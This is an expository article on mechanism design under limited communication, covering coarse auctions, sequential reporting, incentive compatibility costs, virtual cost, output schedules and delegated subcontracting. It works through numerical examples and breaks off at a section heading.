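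But the company has to know the distributions to choose such cells. If it doesn't, equal cells still guarantee a loss of at most 1/k, and no other auction can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster as k grows. The guarantee is equally weak if the bidders' values are related. Suppose both values always lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and the form has ten equal boxes. Alice and Bob then always tick the same box, so the company can do no better than choose between them at random. Its average loss is 0.017, ten times the loss from the same form when values are spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1.

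With more than two bidders and one bit each, the company can go down a list and make each person an offer. Suppose there are four bidders, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. If the first three refuse, the last gets the week free, and her value averages 0.5. The third should therefore get it only if his value is above 0.5, which raises the winner's expected value between these two to 0.625. That becomes the second person's threshold, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.695 for the first. The winner's value then averages 0.742, compared with 0.736 in the best symmetric auction and 0.8 with unlimited messages.

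The optimal auction does slightly better by also giving the last person a threshold. If everyone says "low", the week goes back to the first person, whose "low" covers the widest range. With values spread evenly, the optimal auction's loss falls at least as fast as 1/n as the number of bidders n grows, while the loss in the best symmetric auction falls only in proportion to (log n)/n.

### What the order of reports adds

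Alice and Bob answered at the same time, but people can often make better use of a few messages by taking turns. An example from Mookherjee and Tsumagari illustrates this with two suppliers, A and B, who must both work on each unit. One unit is worth 38 to the principal and two are worth 50. The table gives the suppliers' possible costs per unit, two for A and three for B.

| A's cost | B's cost | Chance | Best order | Surplus |
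|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 2 units | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/8 | 2 units | 30 |
| 0 | 30 | 1/4 | 1 unit | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 1/4 | None | 0 |
| 0 or 10 | 100 | 1/4 | None | 0 |

The surplus averages 12 if the principal knows both costs, but if each agent can send only one bit, B has to give the same answer for two of his three costs.

If they report at the same time and B combines 30 and 100, the principal orders nothing when B's cost is either of these. It misses a surplus of 8 when A's cost is 0 and B's is 30, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 2. If B instead combines 0 and 30, the principal does best to order one unit whenever it gets that message. It then gets 38 instead of 50 when both costs are 0, a loss of 12. When A's cost is 10, it loses 2 whether B's cost is 0 or 30. The average loss is 12/8 + 2/8 + 2/4 = 2.25, so combining 30 and 100 is better.

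Now suppose B hears A's report first. If A's cost is 10, B should combine 30 and 100. The principal wants to order nothing from B at either cost, so the loss is zero. If A's cost is 0, B should combine 0 and 30. The principal then orders one unit at both of these costs, which is a mistake only when B's cost is also 0, where it misses a surplus of 12. That happens one time in eight, so the average loss is 1.5.

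Reversing the order wouldn't help. A's single bit already reveals everything he knows, so he couldn't use it any better after hearing from B.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari use the same reasoning to derive a general rule for protocols. If the number of bits is limited, only one agent should speak at a time. Whenever two agents would speak at once, the principal can ask one of them to wait. That agent can still send the message she would have sent, but she can also adapt it to what she has heard.

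If time is limited, both agents should send one bit in every round. An agent who stays silent could have reported something without adding any delay. An agent who sends three bits at once could send them over three rounds in the same total time and hear the other agent's replies in between. So if each bit takes a day to send and the deadline is in five days, both should answer a yes-or-no question every day. The rule assumes that agents take no time to read messages and that everyone hears every message.

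### How much can taking turns save?

In Alice and Bob's auction, taking turns helps a little. Suppose Alice first says whether her value is above 1/2. If it is, Bob says whether his is above 3/4. If not, he says whether his is above 1/4. Bob wins if he says "yes", and Alice wins otherwise. The wrong person can now win only if both values lie in the same quarter of the range, so the loss is 4 × 1/16 × 1/24 = 1/96. The winner's value averages 21/32, or 0.656, compared with 0.648 when they answer together. (Blumrosen and colleagues print 0.653, but their thresholds give 0.656.)

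Bob could achieve the same result without waiting for Alice by saying whether his value is below 1/4, between 1/4 and 3/4, or above 3/4. This takes two bits instead of one. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that if n bidders take turns in any single-item auction and use m bits in total, they can do at least as well by answering simultaneously with fewer than nm bits. The saving from taking turns may be even smaller in practice, because the auctioneer has to tell bidders what the others have said, and the bit count excludes these messages.

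This is surprising, because taking turns can save exponentially many bits in other problems. The difference arises because each bidder has only one number. Suppose Alice's message determines which of 1,000 questions of the form "is your value above x?" Bob must answer. He can answer all of them in advance by naming which of 1,001 intervals contains his value, which takes ten bits. Answering 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions in advance, such as whether he could use each of 1,000 different sets of computers, would take 1,000 bits.

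### Many items with interacting values

Questions about sets arise when a company sells several items whose values depend on each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are competing for 20 machines. Neither can use fewer than ten, and any eleven are enough, but only certain sets of ten work. A set that works is worth 1 to its owner. The company can create a total value of 2 only by finding a split into two sets of ten, one that works for Alice and one that works for Bob.

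Alice and Bob each have a private list with a yes-or-no entry for each of the 184,756 sets of ten machines. The company needs to know whether there is a set marked "yes" on Alice's list for which the other ten machines are marked "yes" on Bob's. A standard result in computer science is that no protocol can always settle this for two arbitrary lists with far fewer bits than a list has entries. A computer could easily send 184,756 bits, but with 100 machines each list would have about 10^29 entries.

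The company could avoid all this by giving every machine to one team, but that creates a value of only 1, half of what may be possible. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) prove that exponential communication is needed even to guarantee a larger share of the possible value than selling everything as one bundle. They also prove that any protocol that finds the best allocation between two people must reveal a price for every possible bundle, which is more than a billion prices for 30 items.

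The company can use prices to check that it can't improve on an allocation. An allocation passes if switching Alice to another bundle would never benefit her by more than it would hurt Bob. If the company sets the price of each bundle at what Bob would lose without it, Alice can check this by confirming that she wouldn't rather buy a different bundle from the one she was allocated.

If the value of a set were the sum of the values of its machines, the company could hold a separate one-bit auction for each machine, using 200 bits for 100 machines. But Nisan and Segal (2003), in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices*, show that finding the best allocation still takes exponential communication under a milder kind of interaction, where each extra item is worth less to people who already have more.

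### When payments need more bits than the decision

In the auction where Alice speaks first, the company can give her a reason to answer truthfully by charging her 1/3 if she says "high" and wins, and nothing if she says "low" and wins. If her value is exactly 1/2, saying "low" gives her a one-in-four chance of winning a week worth 1/2 for free, and saying "high" gives her a three-in-four chance of winning it for 1/3. Both answers are worth 1/8 to her on average, so she prefers "high" when her value is above 1/2 and "low" when it is below.

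But Alice may regret an honest answer. If she says "high" and then finds out that Bob's value was below 1/4, she will wish she had said "low" and won for free. Economists call a mechanism ex post incentive compatible if nobody ever regrets being honest, even after learning everything the others know, provided that the others were honest too. To achieve this, the company should charge Alice nothing if Bob's value is below 1/4, and 1/2 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4. However, after she says "high", Bob reveals only whether his value is above 3/4. The company knows who should get the week but not what to charge, so it needs another bit from Bob. (It could instead let Alice win for free and pay her 1/2 whenever she loses, but that would be expensive.)

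Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, study the general form of this problem. An ex post incentive compatible protocol has to reveal enough to calculate the payments as well as the decision. The company can accept a weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which honesty only has to be best on average, given what each agent knows when sending a message. But they note that the protocol may then have to hide information from the agents.

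The two suppliers show why. Under the best plan with turns, the principal orders one unit if both costs are 0, but two if A's cost is 10 and B's is 0. If A knew that B's cost was 0, no payments could make him report his own cost truthfully. At a cost of 10, he would need at least 10 more for two units than for one, and at a cost of 0, he would then claim a cost of 10 to get the extra money. But A speaks first and doesn't know B's cost, so the principal can pay him a flat 6 if he reports a cost of 0, and 10 per unit if he reports a cost of 10. If his cost is 0, lying earns him 20 one time in four, or 5 on average, which is less than 6. If his cost is 10, lying loses him 1.5 on average.

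Hearing other agents' messages does no harm if every agent would willingly be honest whatever the others know. Mookherjee and Tsumagari credit this result to a 2007 paper by Van Zandt. Under the weaker standard, an agent who hears others' messages midway can also lie selectively, choosing which type to imitate based on those messages.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari find that the principal can deter such lies in their production model if, among types that have sent the same messages so far, those with higher costs never expect to produce more. When costs follow a sufficiently regular distribution, the best plan meets this condition automatically. The principal can then choose the protocol as if agents were honest but had higher costs. For example, if costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the principal cares only about profit, it should treat a cost of 0.3 as 0.6. The extra 0.3 is there because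 ordering more from an agent means paying more to agents with lower costs, who could otherwise imitate him. Mookherjee and Tsumagari's case for letting agents choose their own output relies on the same result.

### How large can the extra cost be?

Fadel and Segal showed that incentives can raise the number of bits needed. They found that the increase can be exponential under the Bayesian standard, but left open how large it can be under the ex post standard. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can also be exponential under the ex post standard, even with only two people. In the paper's example, Bob knows a string of n binary digits and doesn't care which outcome is chosen. Alice can accept only two neighbouring outcomes, numbered i and i + 1, and which of them she gets depends on her preferences and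 on Bob's ith digit. If both are honest, Alice describes her preferences and Bob names the outcome, which takes 13 bits when n = 1,000.

Keeping Alice honest takes far more. One of her possible types values outcome i + 1 at about 2^i dollars more than outcome i, but the rule gives her outcome i if Bob's ith digit is 1. She will accept this only if she is paid about 2^i dollars more with outcome i than with outcome i + 1. Because of her other possible types, this difference cannot be much larger, and it must be negligible when the digit is 0.

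The sum of these differences over all i is the gap between the payments for the first and last outcomes, and this gap identifies Bob's entire string. There are 2^1,000 possible strings, so at least one of the two payments must have at least 2^500 possible values. The protocol therefore needs at least 500 bits.

The example is artificial, since it involves payments of up to about 2^1,000 dollars. But Rubinstein and colleagues cite independent work by Dobzinski and Ron, who found another exponential gap that doesn't need such precise payments but does need a third person. Rubinstein and colleagues also found a second exponential gap, between ex post mechanisms and those in which honesty must be best even if other people behave irrationally. When each agent has only a single number, however, they cite a result that mechanisms with random payments need hardly any extra communication, if honesty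 only has to be best on average over the random draws.

Incentives can also rule out a decision rule. For example, if the company wants to give an item to whoever values it least, no prices can make people answer honestly. In auctions of many items, the same problem can exclude rules that would otherwise allocate the items well with few messages.

*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) proves the first gap of this kind. Two buyers each have several lists of item values, and a bundle is worth its highest total on any one list. If the buyers are honest, a protocol can guarantee 75% of the highest possible total value with a number of bits polynomial in the number of items. An incentive compatible mechanism that guarantees more than about 74.6% needs exponentially many bits.

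The true gap may be much larger. According to *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024), for several standard kinds of preferences, the best known incentive compatible mechanisms without randomness have guarantees worse by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of items. For 100 items, this factor is about ten, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. Researchers suspect that no such mechanism can do better, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared.

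## Letting agents choose their own output

In an auction, the company has to decide who gets the item, so it can use only what it learns from the bidders' messages. When agents produce something, the company can instead offer a payment schedule and let them choose how much to produce, as when the specialist chose her own hours. Mookherjee and Tsumagari proved in 2014 that, for a standard class of production problems with limited messages, every mechanism in which the company sets the amounts is strictly worse than some mechanism in which the agents choose them.

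### One specialist and three contracts

Suppose the company wants a specialist to spend q weeks testing its system, where q can be a fraction. Counting money in units of $10,000, the tests are worth 3q − q²/2 to the company, so each extra week is worth less than the one before. A week of work costs her θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only she knows θ, and she can turn down any contract that would leave her worse off.

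If she sends no message, the company has to order the same number of weeks whatever her cost. It must pay her q to be sure that she accepts, because θ might be 1. It keeps 3q − q²/2 − q, which is largest at q = 2, so it pays 2 for work worth 4 and keeps 2.000. (It could offer less and risk a refusal, but that would lower its average profit.)

With two messages, the company can ask whether her cost is below one half. It orders 2.5 weeks and pays 2.0 if she says yes, or orders 1.5 weeks and pays 1.5 if she says no. At θ = 0.5 she keeps 0.75 either way, so she answers honestly whether her cost is above or below one half. The company keeps 2.375 after a yes and 1.875 after a no, an average of 2.125.

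The company can also leave the number of weeks to her and pay

t(q) = 2 − ((3 − q)/2)².

Under this schedule, working slightly longer pays (3 − q)/2 per extra week. She works until that rate falls to her own weekly cost θ, so (3 − q)/2 = θ and q = 3 − 2θ.

| Her cost per week (θ) | Weeks she chooses | Payment | She keeps | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.31 | 2.44 |
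| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.44 | 0.31 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

The company keeps 2.5 − θ², which averages 2.167. That is also the most it could earn if she could report θ to any number of decimal places.

### Virtual cost

If the company knew θ, it would want 3 − θ weeks of work and would pay only her cost. Under the schedule it gets 3 − 2θ weeks, the amount it would want if her time cost twice as much. The same markup made an agent's cost of 0.3 count as 0.6 earlier, and we can see where it comes from by looking at the price of a single extra week.

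Suppose the company considers getting one more week of work from any specialist whose cost is between 0.50 and 0.51. There is a 1% chance that a specialist's cost is in that range, so covering the cost of the extra work adds about 0.005 to the company's average payment. But someone with a cost of 0.50 could now pass as someone with a cost of 0.51 and keep an extra 0.01 on the added week. To prevent this, the company has to pay her 0.01 more. It must then pay the same extra amount to those just below her, who could otherwise imitate her, and so on down to zero. Half of all specialists have costs below 0.50, so this adds another 0.005 on average. In total, the company spends an average of 0.01 for a 1% chance of an extra week, or 1 per week for work that costs about 0.5.

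In general, the company should treat a cost of θ as

v(θ) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the chance that the cost is θ or less, and f(θ) is the density of costs at θ. Economists call v(θ) the virtual cost. The added term is the rent, the money the company must leave to agents with lower costs for each unit it gets from an agent with cost θ. When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so the virtual cost is 2θ. The company's ideal output maximises 3q − q²/2 − 2θq, which gives q = 3 − 2θ again.

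The company loses much more to her rent than to the shortage of messages. If it knew θ, it would earn 3.167 on average, which is 1.000 more than it can earn under the best schedule when only she knows θ. She keeps 0.833 of that difference as rent, and the other 0.167 is lost because she works fewer weeks than would be efficient. Limiting her to two messages costs the company another 0.042.

Letting the specialist choose her own output doesn't help the company if it sets payments without accounting for her rent. If it paid her the full value of the tests less a fixed fee, she would choose the efficient amount of work, 3 − θ weeks. The fee can't be more than 2, or a specialist with a cost of 1 would refuse. With a fee of 2, the company would keep 2.000, the same as from a single order.

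### The general model

Mookherjee and Tsumagari model two agents, whom we again call Alice and Bob. Each produces an output q at a constant private cost of θ per unit. The two costs are independent, and everyone knows their distributions. The benefit V(q₁, q₂) depends on both outputs, so the right amount for Alice to produce may depend on how much Bob produces.

The company offers the contracts before the agents learn their costs. Once the agents know their costs, they decide whether to take part, then exchange a finite number of messages over one or more rounds. Production must then begin. Later, the company checks the messages and outputs and pays each agent based on the messages and her own output. It gains nothing by also making Alice's pay depend on Bob's output, because she knows nothing about his output beyond what she learned from the messages.

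A centralised mechanism is a special case of a decentralised one, in which the company pays for only one level of output for each set of messages. The best decentralised mechanism therefore can't be worse than the best centralised one. It is harder to show that decentralising is strictly better after counting what the company must pay because agents might exploit their discretion and their messages.

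### Paying agents to follow the plan

Take two of Alice's possible costs, θ and a higher one θ′, at which she is supposed to have sent the same messages so far. From here on, Alice can act as if she had either cost and nobody will notice. Let Q and T be the output and payment she expects if she follows the plan for θ, and Q′ and T′ the same for θ′. She will follow the right plan in both cases only if

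T − θQ ≥ T′ − θQ′ and T′ − θ′Q′ ≥ T − θ′Q.

Adding these and rearranging gives (θ′ − θ)(Q − Q′) ≥ 0, so Alice must never expect to produce more at the higher cost.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari's main technical result is that this condition is also sufficient, once the company removes any messages that the plan never uses. With one round of messages this is a standard result, but with several rounds the payments must also deter the selective lies mentioned earlier. An example with their order of messages shows the difficulty. Alice's cost is 0, 1 or 2. She first says whether it is 0. If it isn't, Bob answers "yes" or "no", with equal chances, and then Alice says whether her cost is 1 or 2. Suppose the company wants these outputs from her:

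| Alice's cost | Output if Bob says "yes" | Output if Bob says "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Output falls as cost rises in the last column, and also from cost 1 to cost 2 after each of Bob's answers, so the plan meets the condition. But if Alice's cost is 0, she could deny it and then decide which of the other two costs to imitate after hearing Bob. No honest Alice follows this strategy, so comparing the honest plans with each other doesn't rule it out.

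The company can work backwards. After "yes", it pays 4 for 2 units and 8 for 6 units, which makes honesty best at costs 1 and 2. After "no", it pays nothing for no output and 1 for 1 unit. If Alice's cost is 0 and she lies about it at the start, she gets 8 after "yes" and 1 after "no", an average of 4.5. The company therefore pays her 4.5 for 4 units if she admits at the start that her cost is 0, so she gains nothing by lying. If her cost is 1, claiming it is 0 would leave her with 0.5, compared with an average of 1 from honesty.

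The general proof does this for every possible history of messages. It assigns an output to each agent who reaches that history by lying, so that output never rises with cost and the average stays what it was before the lie. In the example, a zero-cost Alice who lied would be assigned 7 units after "yes" and 1 after "no", which average to the 4 units she should have produced.

### Why discretion is then a pure gain

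Under these payments, an agent with cost θ earns a rent equal to the sum (strictly, the integral) of the expected outputs at all costs above θ. The output at any cost x therefore adds to the rent of everyone with a cost below x, and the chance of meeting such a person is F(x). Averaging over all costs, the company expects to pay each agent her virtual cost times her output. Its expected profit is the average of

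V(q₁, q₂) − v₁(θ₁)q₁ − v₂(θ₂)q₂.

The company can now ignore incentives and look for the plan that maximises this average within the limits on messages. The best plan never requires more output at a higher cost, for the same reason as in the two inequalities above. The benefit depends only on the outputs, so if the plan for θ′ required more output than the plan for θ, the company could do better by using one of the two plans at both costs.

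This step requires the virtual cost to rise with the actual cost, which it does for many common distributions. But if 10% of specialists had costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the other 90% had costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the virtual cost would drop from 1.0 to about 0.56 as θ passed 0.5. The company would want more work from a specialist just above that point than from one just below it, and no payments could achieve this.

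Because there are finitely many possible message histories, some range of Alice's costs must lead to the same messages. Under a centralised mechanism she produces the same amount throughout that range, but the company's ideal amount falls steadily as her virtual cost rises. If the company keeps Bob's output unchanged and lets Alice's vary with her cost, profit rises at almost every cost in the range. This requires no additional messages, and Alice's virtual cost already includes her rent.

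In the example with one specialist, an order for 2.5 weeks is ideal only if her cost is 0.25. If her cost is 0, the ideal is 3 weeks, and the order loses 0.125 in virtual profit. Averaged over both cells, these losses come to 0.042, the difference between 2.167 and 2.125.

To ensure that the gain is strict, Mookherjee and Tsumagari assume that the benefit is smooth and strictly concave, and that the first small amount of each output is extremely valuable, so that the ideal amount is never zero. The example doesn't meet this last condition, but it doesn't need to, because the ideal amount never falls below one week. Discretion gains nothing, however, if each week of tests is worth 10 to the company up to two weeks and nothing after that, because the company would then want two weeks whatever her cost.

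### Discretion and messages together

Letting agents choose doesn't make messages useless when their outputs interact. Suppose Alice and Bob both test the system and some of their work overlaps. The benefit is

4q₁ + 4q₂ − (q₁² + q₂²)/2 − q₁q₂/2,

and each has a weekly cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Messages | Company sets the weeks | Agents choose the weeks |
|---|---|---|
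| None | 6.000 | 6.333 |
| One bit each | 6.333 | 6.417 |
| Unlimited | 6.444 | 6.444 |

Without messages, the company does best to order two weeks of work each from Alice and Bob or to offer each of them the schedule t(q) from before. With one bit each, they can report whether their cost is below one half. If Alice says yes and Bob says no, the company orders three weeks from her and one from him. If it instead lets them choose how long to work, with payments that depend on both messages, she works between 2.5 and 3.5 weeks and he works between 0.5 and 1.5. Each person's choice then depends on their own exact cost and on whether the other's cost is below one half.

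Discretion without messages happens to be worth as much here as one bit each with orders, but messages become more valuable if the agents' work overlaps more. Suppose the coefficient on q₁q₂ is 0.8 instead of one half, and the two 4s are 10s so that nobody's ideal output is negative. One bit each with orders then adds 0.694 to the profit from fixed orders, while discretion without messages still adds only 0.333. The theorem compares each centralised mechanism with a decentralised one that has the same messages, so it doesn't imply that a company should stop asking agents questions once it lets them choose their output.

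### Testing the premises

Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, points out that besides costless communication and commitment, the revelation principle requires costless information processing and contract writing, and no collusion among agents. The theorem drops only the assumption of costless communication, and it adds some assumptions of its own.

**Outputs must be separate.** If two suppliers must work together on every unit, Alice can't produce a little more without Bob. The same problem arises if their outputs must add up to a fixed total, or if the company has a single item to allocate. One agent's choice would have to respond to a detail that the other couldn't report. The strict result doesn't cover these cases, so auctioneers have good reason to decide the allocation themselves.

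**The company must keep its promises.** A specialist with a cost of 0.5 a week chooses two weeks and keeps 0.75. Her choice reveals her cost, so if the company needs more tests next year, it can offer to pay only that cost, leaving her nothing. If she works only one week this year, she keeps 0.5 and the company concludes that her cost is 1. Next year it offers her 2 for two weeks of work, and she keeps 1. She makes 1.5 over the two years instead of 0.75, so the schedule no longer gives her a reason to choose two weeks. A single order doesn't have this problem, because it reveals nothing about her cost. If the company can't commit to any payments and can only decide who makes which decision, as in the model of Alonso and colleagues, centralisation is sometimes better.

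**The company must be able to observe output.** Random errors in its record of her weeks do little harm if they average zero and their size doesn't depend on how long she works. They reduce her expected payment by a quarter of their variance whatever she chooses, so the company can add that amount to every payment, and a specialist who cares only about average pay will make the same choice as before. Coarse records do more harm. If the company can tell only whether she has reached 1.5 weeks and whether she has reached 2.5, she will stop at one of those points, and its profit falls back to 2.125. If it can count weeks but can't tell careful tests from careless ones, it will pay for her time whether or not she tests carefully.

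The 2012 version of the paper assumes that reading takes no time, but the result doesn't depend on this. Mookherjee and Tsumagari reach the same conclusion in their 2008 version, where reading also takes time. Both versions assume that everyone has time to read the contract before the clock starts.

**Agents must not collude.** In Alice and Bob's example, Bob works two thirds of a week more if Alice reports a high cost. With the simplest payments that fit the proof, this raises his earnings by about 0.33 on average. Mookherjee and Tsumagari's payments also give an agent the same expected earnings whichever message she sends. This keeps Alice honest if nobody interferes, but Bob could change her mind with a very small bribe. The company can make bribery more expensive by refusing to pay for outputs that no honest sender of her message would choose, but an agent whose cost is close to the boundary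 would still be cheap to bribe.

**One number must describe each agent.** The proof ranks agents by cost, and there may be no such ranking if Alice has one cost for running tests and another for writing them up. A company could still post a price for every combination of the two tasks, and the best such price list would be at least as good as the best set of orders. But the list would no longer be guaranteed to be strictly better, and the simple formula for finding it would be lost.

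Paying for output also works only if the private number is the specialist's own cost. Suppose she knows that the system has already failed and more tests would be pointless. The benefit of an extra week then depends on her private knowledge too. The schedule lets the company use what she knows about her time without asking her, but not what she knows about the system, so she would still work 3 − 2θ weeks.

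### Is output just another message?

A specialist who works 2.2 weeks reveals that her cost is (3 − 2.2)/2 = 0.4, which she had no other way to tell the company. The comparison may therefore be unfair, because the company limits her to two messages when it gives the orders but lets her choose from infinitely many outputs when she decides. Melumad and colleagues accept that actions can partly take the place of reports.

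Part of the answer is that messages have to arrive before production starts, while output can be checked afterwards. The company can take as long as it likes to check it, as Mookherjee and Tsumagari state explicitly in their 2008 version. This difference in timing matters when there are two agents. If Alice and Bob choose their weeks without sending messages, the company eventually learns both costs exactly, but it earns 6.333 instead of 6.444 because the information comes too late for either of them to adjust to the other.

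The objection is much stronger with one agent, because there is nobody else to inform. Suppose the company can set a price for only two amounts of work. It does best to offer 2.0 for 2.5 weeks and 1.5 for 1.5 weeks, and the specialist picks one. This is the same arrangement as the two orders, and the profit is again 2.125. The example supports Melumad and colleagues' earlier point that, for a single agent, picking from a short list is much like ticking a box.

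| Number of orders, or of amounts with a price | Company's average profit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 2.125 |
| 3 | 2.148 |
| 4 | 2.156 |
| 10 | 2.165 |
| No limit | 2.167 |

In the example with one agent, the gain from 2.125 to 2.167 comes from a contract with infinitely many prices. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how hard such a contract is to write. The schedule t(q) covers every possible amount of work in one line. Melumad and colleagues cite an argument by Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that a simple formula costs no more to write for infinitely many cases than for two. They reply that many contracts depend on several measures of quantity, quality and technology, which no simple formula can link to the right payment, so the parties have to write out a list, and each item adds to the cost of writing and enforcing the contract.

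A short price list doesn't always produce fine adjustment either. The company could pay 1 per week for the first 1.5 weeks and 0.5 per week for the next week. The specialist chooses how long to work, but because her cost per week is constant, she always works to the end of a price band, either 1.5 or 2.5 weeks. Her payments are the same as under the two orders.

A single price can be enough, however, if each extra week is harder for her than the last. Suppose her total cost is θq + q²/2, and the company charges her a fee of 0.125 and pays her 1.5 per week. She works until her marginal cost reaches 1.5, so she chooses 1.5 − θ weeks, a different amount for every θ. The company earns 1.083 on average, the most that any mechanism could earn, while the best pair of orders earns 1.063. The objection is much weaker in this case, because the contract contains only two numbers and the pair of orders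 needs four.

### Choosing between a price and an order

Mookherjee and Tsumagari conclude that taxes are better than quantitative controls, and that firms should let workers make production decisions. In their 2008 version, they recommend combining this with central control over contracts, which they associate with Japanese firms. These conclusions concern payments designed to guide workers' choices. If the company offered the specialist a flat 0.6 per week, she would work as many weeks as the company allowed if her weekly cost were below 0.6, and none if it were above.

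The right schedule also depends on how much the principal minds paying. In one of Mookherjee and Tsumagari's applications, a regulator pays two firms to cut pollution. If each dollar of tax revenue costs society an extra 30 cents, the regulator should treat a cost of θ as 1.3θ + 0.3F(θ)/f(θ). When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the regulator should treat a cost of 0.5 as 0.8, while a company that cares only about profit should treat it as 1.0. If raising money cost society nothing, the regulator could ignore the rent and pay firms for the full benefit of each additional cut.

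The theorem guarantees a gain but not a large one. In the example with one specialist, replacing a single order with the schedule is worth $1,667 to the company. If the company already uses two orders, the gain is $417, and with ten orders it is $17. The gain is also smaller when the company needs an amount close to a fixed target. If the value of extra weeks declined ten times as quickly, the schedule would be worth $167 more than the single order.

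An exact record of her time may cost more than that. Checking that she has completed an agreed 2.5 weeks is probably easier than measuring whether she has worked 2.3 or 2.4, and two orders are easier to explain than a quadratic formula. A company that would need to spend $500 on better records should therefore keep its two orders. A schedule makes the most sense when the company can already measure output cheaply, costs vary widely, and there is little time for questions before work begins.

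## Letting a manager contract with the others

When agents choose their own output, the company still writes everyone's contract. It could instead contract only with Alice and let her hire, pay and instruct Bob, as a government does when it pays a prime contractor who hires subcontractors. In 1997, Melumad and colleagues compared this arrangement with the company contracting with both agents.

In the model, clauses are costly, so a contract can contain only finitely many "if..., then..." statements. Each "if" is a contingency, which can be a report or an observed action. The question is whether the flexibility gained from Alice's discretion outweighs the loss of control.

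### One job and two people who could do it

Suppose the company needs a week of tests that either Alice or Bob could do. The week would cost each of them between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own cost. If both could report exact costs, the company would give the work to whoever has the lower cost and pay that person the other's cost. This payment averages $667, the lowest possible for an arrangement that always gets the work done.

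With a short contract, the company can ask Alice whether her cost is below $500. It then offers Bob $250 if she says yes and $750 if she says no. If Bob refuses, Alice does the work. To give her a reason to answer truthfully, the company pays her $667 for the work if she said yes and $1,000 if she said no. If her cost is exactly $500, she gains $125 on average whichever answer she gives. The company pays $688 on average.

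Suppose the company pays Alice a flat fee to get the work done. If her own cost is $800, the company would like her to offer Bob $800, so that he does the work whenever he is cheaper. She offers him only $400, because a higher offer, though more likely to be accepted, would also pay him more in the cases where he would have accepted $400. Whatever her cost, her best offer is half of it, so she does too much of the work herself. Economists call this the double marginalisation of rents, because the company buys less from Alice to limit her rent, and she buys less from Bob to limit his.

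The company can correct this by charging Alice when she does the work herself. Suppose it again asks whether her cost is below $500. If she says yes, it pays her $734 and takes back $250 if she does the work. If she says no, it pays her $984 and takes back $750. She now offers Bob half the sum of her cost and the charge.

| Alice's cost | Ideal offer to Bob | Offer if the company decides | Offer if Alice decides |
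|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $250 | $125 |
| $100 | $100 | $250 | $175 |
| $250 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| $400 | $400 | $250 | $325 |
| $600 | $600 | $750 | $675 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $750 | $875 |

Alice's offer still isn't ideal, because the same charge has to apply to every cost in the cell. But it is always half as far from the ideal as the company's own offer. The loss is proportional to the square of that distance, so it falls to a quarter, and the company pays $672 on average.

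### Why the gain is larger than the loss

The general proof by Melumad and colleagues works the same way. They keep the cells and the possible work assignments from the best central contract, and they set the charge so that, at one cost in each cell, Alice decides as the company would want. At other costs, the company's ideal decision changes with her virtual cost (her cost plus the associated rent). A central contract does not adjust for this change within a cell, but Alice responds to the change in her actual cost. If the markup from actual to virtual cost rises with cost, her actual cost changes in the same direction as her virtual cost but by less, so she corrects part of the error and never overshoots.

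More contingencies make the cells narrower, but the argument holds in each cell, so delegation is at least as good for any finite number.

| Answers Alice can give the company | Company hires both | Alice hires Bob, her own work observed | Alice hires Bob, her own work not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750 | $688 | $750 |
| 2 | $688 | $672 | $750 |
| 4 | $672 | $668 | $750 |
| No limit | $667 | $667 | $750 |

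The delegated contracts are also no longer than the central ones. When each person can give one of two answers, Bob's contract needs two contingencies instead of four, because Alice already knows her own cost when she writes it. Alice's contract still has four, but each specifies only a payment, while those in the central contract also specify who works.

The advantage is strict if hearing from Bob is worthwhile and a change in one person's work always calls for a change in the other's. If the two jobs were unrelated, knowing Alice's cost would not help anyone write a better contract for Bob, so there would be no flexibility gain.

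### What the company must be able to observe

If the company sees only that the tests are finished, it can't charge Alice for doing them herself. Asking her more questions doesn't help either, because she would give whichever answer brought the highest fee. The fee has to be $750 because, if Alice's cost were $1,000, she would offer Bob $500, have an even chance of doing the work herself, and so expect to spend $750.

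Melumad and colleagues use this case to show that centralisation can outperform delegation. In their central scheme, the company asks Alice whether her cost is below $500, then offers Bob $250 if it is and $500 if it isn't. With evenly spread costs, this scheme costs $719 on average. Their printed formula gives $594, which is impossibly low because it omits the extra pay that stops a low-cost Alice from claiming a high cost. Under delegation, Alice's decisions still reflect her exact cost, but they are too distorted for the company to benefit from this.

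Observing what Alice pays Bob would also be enough. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992), in *A theory of responsibility centers*, applied this idea to divisions within firms, and Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives the formula. When costs are uniformly distributed from zero, the company should cover half of what Alice pays Bob. In the example, it gives her $500 plus that half. An extra dollar for Bob then costs her only 50 cents, so she offers him an amount equal to her own cost, and the company's average payment falls to $667 without any report from her. For most other distributions, the right share depends on her cost, so she would have to report it.

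### Order, risk and side deals

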